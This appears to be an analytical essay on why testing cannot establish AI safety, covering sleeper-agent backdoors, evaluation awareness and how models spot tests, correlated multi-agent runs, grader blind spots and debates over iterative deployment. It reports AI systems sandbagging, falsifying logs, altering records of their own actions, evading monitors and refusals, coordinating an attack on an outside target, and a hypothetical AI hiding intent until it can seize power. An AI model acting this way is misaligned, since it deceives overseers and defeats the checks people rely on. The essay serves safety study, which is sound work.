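A test may match real use in every respect the tester can think of and still differ in one that changes the model's behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Training on deliberately provoked bad behaviour could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less often without the trigger and looked safer in tests.

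A tester who suspected that the year was the trigger could change it, as with the leap-day program, but she can't try every possible trigger. The study by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a model can behave well in a very large number of tests and still behave badly whenever some untested condition holds. The most troublesome condition would be that nobody is testing the model. Hubinger and colleagues planted their trigger on purpose, so the study doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

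### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025) says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that his company, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first saw it arise spontaneously in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of that model's answers included a remark that the situation could be a test.

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study that included an experimental version of OpenAI's o3. During training meant to improve its abilities, the model increasingly wrote that it was being tested for alignment, going from 2 to 20.6 per cent of alignment tests (tests for unwanted behaviour such as deception). Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, add that this happened before any safety training and that the training included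 no alignment tests. The model had apparently learned to think about how its work would be graded because that helped it score well on ordinary tasks.

The rates are now higher. When Apollo tested Astra, the model mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent at the high setting. In one of the tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. That would normally be a fairly precise estimate, with a 95 per cent interval from about 10 to 27 per 10,000. But Apollo, which had only three days for its work, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

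These counts include only what a model writes in its reasoning, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always write down its awareness of being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best.

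Evidence is mixed on whether models that recognize a test behave differently because of it. In the Apollo and OpenAI study, covert misbehaviour increased when researchers deleted remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning and let it continue, and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Anthropic found only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

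A test can also overstate the danger if a model attacks a target because it believes the target is simulated. AISI found that Astra often considered the possibility that its target was simulated, but couldn't yet tell how much this influenced the attacks. In earlier incidents, models from another developer wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before acting outside their tasks, so a model may believe a target is simulated when it is real.

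### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a pass when a harmful model may be able to recognize tests:

odds of harmful to safe after a pass = odds before × P(pass if harmful) / P(pass if safe)

If a harmful model would pass as often as a safe one, the fraction on the right equals one and the odds don't change, however many tests the model passes.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is harmful, meaning that it would do something dangerous in 1 per cent of real tasks. A safe model would never do so. The table gives the chance that the model is harmful after a run of tests without failure, under different assumptions about how a harmful model behaves in tests.

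| A harmful model | After 1,000 passes | After 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| never recognizes a test | 0.0005% | almost zero |
| recognizes 90% of tests, at random, and behaves well in those | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| has a 20% chance of recognizing every test, and otherwise recognizes none | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| recognizes every test | 10% | 10% |

If a model fails to recognize one test in ten, at random, testing only takes ten times as long. A model that consistently recognizes tests is a much bigger problem. In the third row, more testing doesn't help, because it is limited by the same kind of doubt as any unrepresentative test.

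Whether a model misses tests at random therefore matters more than how often it recognizes them. Anthropic had reason to fear that the misses aren't random. In the safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025 and quoted by Willison, Anthropic explains why it withheld the full results of a set of tests on extreme behaviour such as blackmail. The tests were many variants of only three scenarios, and the model had often remarked that they were tests. Anthropic expected that it had recognized the other variants too, without saying so. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of another model for a similar reason.

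### Making tests harder to recognize

Testers can try to make tests more realistic by replaying real sessions. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of these, far less than in Apollo's tests but well above the 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. Replayed conversations also carry traces of the original model. When Li and colleagues regenerated as many as the last nine messages of real conversations, the original model's family still affected how test-like the result seemed.

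Hobbhahn says a model can also mistake an accurate scenario for a fake one because it has false information about the world, such as today's date. His team once had to rewrite a test because OpenAI's o4-mini rejected the idea that a model called o4 could exist.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can instead try to suppress its awareness of being tested. They do this with activation steering, which Angell and colleagues used to make harmful answers more common. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then steered it to behave in tests as it did with real users. The result is encouraging, but they had trained the difference into the model themselves and knew what to look for.

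Anthropic tried the same approach on Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary commercial model. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than its tests indicated. It also suggested a more innocent explanation: checking for signs of a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also check in real use. Steering reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested much more than its unspoken awareness.

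An easier remedy is to discard the runs in which the model mentions a test. When OpenAI did so with the replayed tasks, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence that test awareness doesn't explain all of the improvement, but Hobbhahn asks of any such result how far anyone should trust the remaining 80 per cent of runs if 20 per cent mention a test.

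### Copies that act together

The classical bound treats each run as a separate piece of evidence. If runs tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two runs, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. For estimating an average failure rate, *n* runs carry as much information as

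*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Statisticians call this the *effective sample size*.

| Correlation between runs | Effective size of 1,200 runs | Effective size of a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 546 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

If the results of test runs have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, no number of runs can provide more information than ten independent ones. A failure-free test of 1,200 independent runs supports a failure rate below one in 400 at 95 per cent confidence, while ten runs support only a rate below about one in four. The limit of ten is a rough guide here because the formula behind it strictly applies to estimated averages and not to failure-free tests.

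A tester who wants to know one model's failure rate, and who draws a fresh situation for every run, gets independent results even though all copies of the model share the same weights. Results become correlated when many runs share a situation, such as the same badly worded instructions or the same flaw in the harness, or when the copies communicate.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how strong the second effect can be. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for a hacking evaluation, intending to isolate them from one another. Roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, though they recognized that this was outside their assigned tasks. Of 533 agents already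 exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. METR also found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone.

Correlation changes the pattern of harm as well as the strength of the evidence. If each of 1,200 independent agents has a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving on a given day, about 12 will misbehave, and the number will nearly always be between 5 and 20. With a correlation of 0.1, the average is still 12, but the standard deviation rises from about 3 to 38. Most days would have few or no failures, and an occasional day would have a hundred or more. A developer who had watched several quiet days could easily underestimate the risk.

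When testing a single agent, testers can keep the runs independent by isolating them, restarting each from a clean state and varying the tasks. But if customers will run many agents that can reach one another, isolated tests don't reflect how the agents will be used. Testers must then treat the whole group as the system being tested, so a trial with 1,200 agents counts as one test.

OpenAI has begun with a simpler test, in which it placed single agents in a simulated setting with a message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent, while Astra engaged in 27 per cent and never followed them. OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements don't cover communication between agents working for the same user, although it had noticed such communication in internal testing.

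### Retraining as a repair

A programmer who corrects the car park machine's end-of-month error changes a few lines and can see what else depends on them. But training a language model to stop doing something can change any of its weights, and no one can inspect those changes to see what else they affect. This makes it harder to apply reliability growth models, which already work poorly when repairs introduce new faults.

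Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that narrow training can change unrelated behaviour, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. Developers don't normally repair a model by training it on bad examples, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no such effect when they looked for it in the experimental o3 training run. But the GPT-4o result means that developers can't assume in general that training on one behaviour leaves others unchanged.

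Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the experimental model late in its capabilities training with the o3 that OpenAI released after alignment training. In one test, the model had a reason to falsify a log. In another, it was told that a high score would prevent its release, to see whether it would deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

| | Before alignment training | Released model |
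|---|---|---|
| Falsified the log | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Reasoned about grading or oversight in the log test | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Misbehaved in the sandbagging test | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Reasoned about grading or oversight in the sandbagging test | 23.5% | 54.5% |

By a simple count of failures, the log problem was nearly solved, but the sandbagging problem had become six times worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to keep honest logs for good reasons or merely stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. In the Apollo and OpenAI study, training against deception at least doubled the rate of evaluation awareness as a side effect.

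Later models show a similar mixture, with more improvements than setbacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures but was slightly easier to misdirect with harmful standing instructions. On OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, this difference is too large to attribute to chance. Less serious flags fell from 19.5 to 13.6 per cent of tasks. But flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent, and Astra's written reasoning was less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

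Some improvements have carried over to situations outside the training, which is the best available sign that a problem has really been fixed. OpenAI built two tests after it finished training Astra. In the first, an automatic reviewer refuses the agent permission for an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In the second, the agent meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra still did so in 19 per cent.

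Developers also rerun old tests on each new model, as OpenAI does with previously successful attacks. These tests easily catch a change as large as the one in o3's sandbagging, but they are much less useful for finding rare side effects. If retraining raised the rate of some dangerous action from one in a million to one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and would have to be looking for it. Bloomfield and Rushby object to relying on fine-tuning to make a model safe, because it leaves the model to guard against itself.

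### Graders that miss failures

Someone or something must still decide whether each run failed, which is harder when the work is difficult to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training the model on human approval, a standard method, made it more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on the reading questions and 18 per cent on the programs.

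Model graders can read far more than people can, but they also make mistakes. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts from the July incident and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". One automated search identified 96 transcripts in which agents had altered the record of their own actions, and the investigators then found several cases it had missed. A search for agents interested in such tampering found at least 20 per cent, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found around 50 per cent. Even a perfect grader could have reached the wrong verdict on the altered transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, because they contained some false entries.

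The tasks may be faulty too. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake.

Missed failures are harder to deal with than false alarms, because a person can recheck every run that a grader flags but can't recheck all the others. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in 10,000 and the grader catches 80 per cent of those cases. One unflagged run in 50,000 then contains a missed failure. People would have to read about 150,000 unflagged transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, and more to estimate how many there are.

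Testers can instead plant known failures and count how many the grader catches. OpenAI does this for the most serious class of misbehaviour, in which an agent acts on a broader harmful plan. Its monitor has never flagged a genuine case, only artificial ones and false alarms. No such flag appeared in the 54,218 replayed tasks, which would support a rate below one in 18,000 if the monitor caught every case. But as with tendencies planted in a model, real cases may be harder to find than planted ones, especially if the agent is trying to hide them. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

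Dong and colleagues have a more dependable method for simple classifiers, which assumes that two images of different kinds always differ by at least a certain amount. Any image closer than that to a correctly labelled one must then have the same label, so a computer can check thousands of slightly altered images without a person looking at them. No equivalent rule holds for requests to a language model, since one added word can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one.

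### What is easier about testing AI

AI developers also have advantages that the engineers of aircraft and reactors lack. They can copy a model exactly, return it to an earlier point in a conversation and run it again with one thing changed. The experiments that deleted or inserted remarks about being tested depended on this. An accident investigator can't return a pilot to the moment before a mistake and change an instrument reading.

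Replay also makes comparisons between models more precise. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 54,218 tasks with the same preceding conversations, so neither model had an easier set. A manufacturer comparing two versions of a car, by contrast, has to allow for different roads, weather and drivers.

Access to internal activity may eventually provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests. When a model misbehaves, investigators can also look for causes in more places. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in similar situations, read complete transcripts and search the training data for earlier incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour still develops.

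These advantages depend on access and money. METR spent about $400,000 on computing over six days at OpenAI, or around $300 for each transcript it had. It couldn't rerun the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

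## Arguments about iterative AI development under these limits

AI companies mostly make their models safer by iteration. They test a model, release it, watch how it fails and try to correct the failures in the next version. Researchers who agree that testing can't demonstrate a very low failure rate still disagree about how dangerous this practice is. Some expect it to end in a disaster that nobody survives to learn from, while others expect smaller failures to give enough warning. A third group thinks counting failures is the wrong way to judge an AI system.

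### Failures that leave no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes the building of superhuman AI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such an AI, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, sets out the part of the argument that concerns testing. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

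Two of his examples are space probes. The Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years, and NASA had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Engineers could correct faults from Earth only while the radio link worked, so they could not correct this one.

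NASA lost the Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that propellant vapour leaked past a valve for eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, well-understood physics and vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

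Yudkowsky argues that AI developers are in a worse position because they can experiment safely only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and the safety methods they develop must then work on AI that could. Better test design can't remove this difference, because a weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't overpower humanity, while a strong one may conclude that it can. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A thief who wants the billion will repay the ten, so the repayment is no more informative than a pass from a model that recognizes every test.

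AI companies will have many chances to correct small mistakes, but Yudkowsky doesn't think this answers his argument. France could lose many skirmishes and learn from each, but it couldn't go back and extend its border fortifications after Germany had conquered it in 1940. He also doesn't accept that gradual progress solves the problem. A passage quoted in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts a period when people can observe failures and learn from them with a later one when "failure kills the observer". Even if AI moves smoothly from the first period to the second, developers still have to apply what they learned in the first to the second.

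Yudkowsky says that experiments on weaker AI won't teach enough. He denies claiming that they teach nothing, as critics have accused him of doing. In the discussion below his essay, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks agrees that each new level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. But he expects work with weaker systems to reduce that chance substantially, depending on how much time developers have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He and another commenter see the dispute as being about how much such work helps, which the essay doesn't settle.

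This criticism seems right. The space probes show that a project with only one try can fail despite excellent preparation, but not how often this happens or how much lessons from weak AI will carry over to strong AI. Lawfare's review also calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Yudkowsky's argument implies that developers can't use reliability growth models for a kind of failure that ends the project, because those models need a list of failures and the project would end at the first one. Developers can still count the time that has passed without such a failure, but that supports only the weak bounds of failure-free testing.

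### Engineering for a single try

Some systems do work the first time. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to be a physicist at an engineering company, describes one in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* His colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe that worked even though they couldn't test it in the sun's outer atmosphere, where the probe flies.

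Byrnes attributes such successes to deep understanding. The engineers know exactly what the device must do and in what conditions, and they have a model of how it works that predicts its performance. They design their tests to produce large amounts of data to compare with that model, not just a pass or a fail. A mismatch can reveal a problem nobody had thought of, even when the device passes.

He was answering Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who had written in 2021 that "we'll get there" by adopting safety practices common in other engineering fields. Achiam also called for detailed specifications of what AI systems should do and how much error to accept, perhaps hundreds of pages long.

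Byrnes agrees that these practices are the minimum for a system that gets no second chance, but doubts that anyone knows how to apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means AI that could found and run an innovative company on its own. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written a specification for running its cloud computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist yet. An AI that could build a company like that would be valuable because it could do things its developers hadn't thought of.

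A developer could instead specify only what the AI must not do, as Russell proposes with his red lines. Byrnes replies that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it followed to the letter. If it followed the spirit of the rules, the single rule "don't do bad things" would be enough, but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys that rule.

Current practice supports Achiam's approach more than Byrnes's argument suggests. One commenter points out that much of the safety work on models such as ChatGPT is writing very long specifications, which grow as the models improve. Another thinks these specifications work fairly well for current models. Byrnes's objection, however, is about systems that act in situations unlike any their developers have tested. He compares relying on earlier tests of such systems to declaring a car safe in cold rain because it drives well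 on a warm indoor track.

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* applies oil refinery standards to AI research. Its author, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, reports that a well-run refinery accepts a chance of roughly one in 10,000 per year of a single death from any one source. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above three in a million.

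On this basis the engineer would stop AI development. But the survey figure consists of opinions. The engineer also admits that it covers the whole field over an unlimited time, while the refinery's limit covers one hazard for one year. These differences could account for a few factors of ten, but probably not for the whole gap between the death of one worker and the death of everyone.

### What releasing in stages changes

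OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, releasing successive models gradually so that it and society can learn from real use while the stakes are still fairly low. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect an AI system will have to prove reliable on unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a system that dangerously misreads its instructions would usually be caught early.

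The survival formula from failure-free testing shows how much of this benefit comes from the stages themselves. Suppose a system has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, and its developer wants to increase the total to *T* hours in stages that end at *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on. Under the flat prior, the chance of completing the first stage without a failure is *t*₀/*t*₁, the chance of then completing the second is *t*₁/*t*₂, and the chance of completing all of them is

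*t*₀/*t*₁ × *t*₁/*t*₂ × … × *t*ₙ₋₁/*T* = *t*₀/*T*

Multiplying the chances of surviving each stage cancels the intermediate totals of hours, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a million hours without a failure, whether its use grows in one jump or by 10 per cent at a time. The step size wouldn't matter under any other prior either, as long as the system and the way it is used stay the same, because surviving every stage is the same event as surviving the whole period.

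Small steps do reduce the cost of the first failure. Suppose the developer counts failures only at the end of each stage, and permanently stops if there have been any. If each stage multiplies the total hours by *r*, the flat prior predicts *r* − 1 failures in a stage on average. The developer reaches that stage only if every earlier one was free of failures, and each of those had a 1/*r* chance of being so. Adding up the stages gives

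expected number of failures = *r*(1 − *t*₀/*T*)

| Growth from 1,000 to about a million hours | Chance of no failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| One jump | 0.1% | 999 |
| Tenfold steps | 0.1% | 10 |
| Doublings | 0.1% | 2 |
| Steps of 10% | 0.1% | 1.1 |

If each failure is a wrong refund, the developer should clearly take small steps. But if the developer could not recover from even one failure, all four plans have the same 99.9 per cent chance of disaster.

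The outlook is much better if the system may be free of dangerous faults. Suppose that after the first 1,000 hours there is a 90 per cent probability that it has none, and that the flat prior describes the remaining cases. The chance of reaching a million hours without a failure is then just over 90 per cent, and it stays above 90 per cent however far use grows. If use jumped straight to a million hours, the developer would expect about 100 failures, compared with 0.2 if use grew by doubling, but the chance of at least one failure would be about 10 per cent either way.

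Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how far ahead an operator can plan as a fleet of self-driving vehicles grows. In their example, the operator is 92 per cent confident beforehand that the vehicles have no dangerous fault, and wants 95 per cent confidence of having no accident. A fleet with an accident-free record can drive a further five times the distance it has already driven. If the fleet stays the same size, the operator can plan five years ahead after one safe year. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the operator can plan only about a year and a half ahead. By the same reasoning, the operator of an AI service whose use grew tenfold every year could never plan more than about nine months ahead.

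These calculations assume that the system stays the same, but AI developers replace their models frequently. Zhao and colleagues show that if an assessor is certain that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, she can count the old version's safe operation as evidence for the new one. If she has some doubt, a longer record for the old version can, in the worst case, make her less confident in the new one, because the record may make it more likely that the old version was safe and the new one isn't.

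Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar argument, in which engineers build trust through small improvements. The engineers replace one weak part at a time and leave each version in service long enough to collect a convincing record. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this could eventually lead to ultra-high reliability, but only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. Even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift the load onto another that can't bear it. The requirement for simple, well-understood interactions is hard to meet when each new version comes from retraining a language model.

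### Minor failures as warnings

Releasing a system in stages can prevent a disaster only if the developer learns more from the early stages than that no disaster has happened yet. In aviation, airlines and manufacturers must report serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, as well as accidents, and investigators look for the causes. Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades that these reporting schemes have operated, though aircraft and training have also improved.

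Nuclear engineers call such events *precursors*. For each one, they estimate the probability that further equipment failures or operator mistakes would have led to reactor core damage. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut off emergency cooling water, but they discovered the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake and took more than two hours to find the valve, and part of the core melted. The Davis-Besse incident had given clear warning of the problem, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

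Suppose a fault causes an event from time to time. A share *c* of these events are catastrophic and the rest are mild. After each mild event, there is a probability *d* that the developer notices it, finds the cause and removes it. If the system stays in use long enough, the chance that a catastrophe happens before the developer removes the fault is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*d*)

The table assumes that one event in 100 is catastrophic.

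| Chance that a mild event leads to the removal of its cause | Chance that a catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |

This is the best argument for iteration. Even a developer who learns from only half of the mild events would avoid 98 per cent of the catastrophes that such faults would otherwise cause. Bishop and colleagues cite a similar result: if engineers have some chance of removing a fault after each accident or near miss, the expected number of accidents over a system's lifetime has an upper limit. But they warn that attempts to repair machine learning systems may make the failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

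A precursor is informative only if it has the same cause as the disaster it is meant to predict. The AI agents that attacked outside targets during tests in July 2026 did limited damage. If they attacked because they pursue a goal regardless of the limits people set, the incidents were valuable warnings, because the same tendency could cause much greater harm in a more capable agent. If the main cause was a badly worded instruction or a faulty test, better instructions and tests might prevent a repeat without making the next model any less dangerous.

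Some faults may not show up in minor failures first. An AI that waited to act against people until it was likely to succeed would behave well until then, so its first failure could be catastrophic. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that the outcome depends partly on when such a tendency appears. If it appears early, researchers can study it in weak models, although the lessons may not carry over to stronger ones. If it appears late, developers may be able to use trustworthy AI for safety research before then.

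Repairs can also stop the mild events that warn of a danger while leaving the danger in place. MIRI's engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare, which the driver discovers only when she needs it. If developers catch a model deceiving them in a test and train it until it passes, they may have taught it to be honest or only to pass such tests. Suppose each repair has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the mild events while leaving the catastrophic ones possible. In the 50 per cent row of the table, the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 2 to 12 per cent.

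### Judging the disposition instead of the record

Two AIs might both pass every test even though one has no wish to seize power and the other would seize it as soon as it could succeed. They differ in disposition, meaning what each would do given the chance. Byrnes suggests that specifications and tests for AGI should deal with its motivation or disposition rather than its individual actions, but he admits that he doesn't know how to do this.

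MIRI's engineer hopes for a science of cognition that would let developers predict an artificial mind's behavior and directly change its motives. The engineer guesses that a clear demonstration of this ability might reduce the risk of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100, but doesn't think humanity is on track to develop the science in the next few years.

But inspectors still need probabilities. Even if an AI either has a dangerous disposition or lacks one, just as a program is either correct or incorrect, they can't be certain which. Their claim that it lacks one is a claim of faultlessness limited to one kind of fault, and they need to say how probable it is.

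The consequences of misjudging an AI's disposition also matter, as the consequences of error did for the aircraft design with a 90 per cent probability of being fault-free. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that she understands the AI's disposition needs something like Strigini's backup claim, with evidence about how the AI would behave if she is wrong. Tests can supply some of that evidence.

Experts have been badly wrong about systems they had studied carefully. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. Their 2022 paper mentions early Space Shuttle software that had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Tests can expose mistakes this large. About 200 realistic test starts would have had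 a 95 per cent chance of revealing the Shuttle's fault.

It's also unclear whether a language model has a single disposition to discover. Astra attacked targets outside its task 30 times as often under vague instructions as under explicit ones. If this tendency varies continuously with the situation, failure rates for different situations may describe the model better than a verdict that it is safe or dangerous. A single disposition is a better description of a model that behaves well until one condition holds and then always behaves badly, like the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to insert security flaws. Failure counts are also most misleading for models of this kind.

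### What would have to be true

Three estimates account for most of the disagreement: how likely a system is to have no fault that could cause an irrecoverable failure, how many such faults would cause milder failures first, and how often developers would learn from those. Let *P* be the probability that the system has no such fault, *s* the share of faults that give no mild warning, and *w* the chance, from the formula for precursors, that a catastrophe comes first when a fault does give warning. If a faulty system has only one such fault and stays in use long enough for the fault to show itself, then

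P(catastrophe) = (1 − *P*) × (*s* + (1 − *s*)*w*)

The next table compares two invented assessors. Both assume that one event in 100 is catastrophic when a fault does give warning.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the system has no such fault | 50% | 10% |
| Share of faults that give no mild warning | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that a mild event leads to the removal of its cause | 50% | 10% |
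| Resulting chance of catastrophe | 1.5% | 49% |

The two assessors could agree on every statistical result about testing and still reach estimates that differ by more than a factor of 30. Only some of their differences are easy to investigate. Developers can trace the causes of minor incidents and ask whether the same causes could produce serious ones. They can also count how often a problem returns after a repair, though this wouldn't reveal a problem that the repair had hidden rather than fixed.

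It's harder to establish which failures are irrecoverable. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it may not be able to withdraw one that has copied itself elsewhere or disabled its shutdown mechanism. The Viking engineers could also correct mistakes until one of their corrections left them unable to make any more.

The probability that the system has no such fault is the hardest estimate to justify, because evidence from the design of language models is weak. It would also have to change the most to meet a strict limit. The optimist's 1.5 per cent is about 5,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million. To meet that limit with her other estimates unchanged, she would have to be 99.99 per cent sure that the system had no such fault, instead of 50 per cent.
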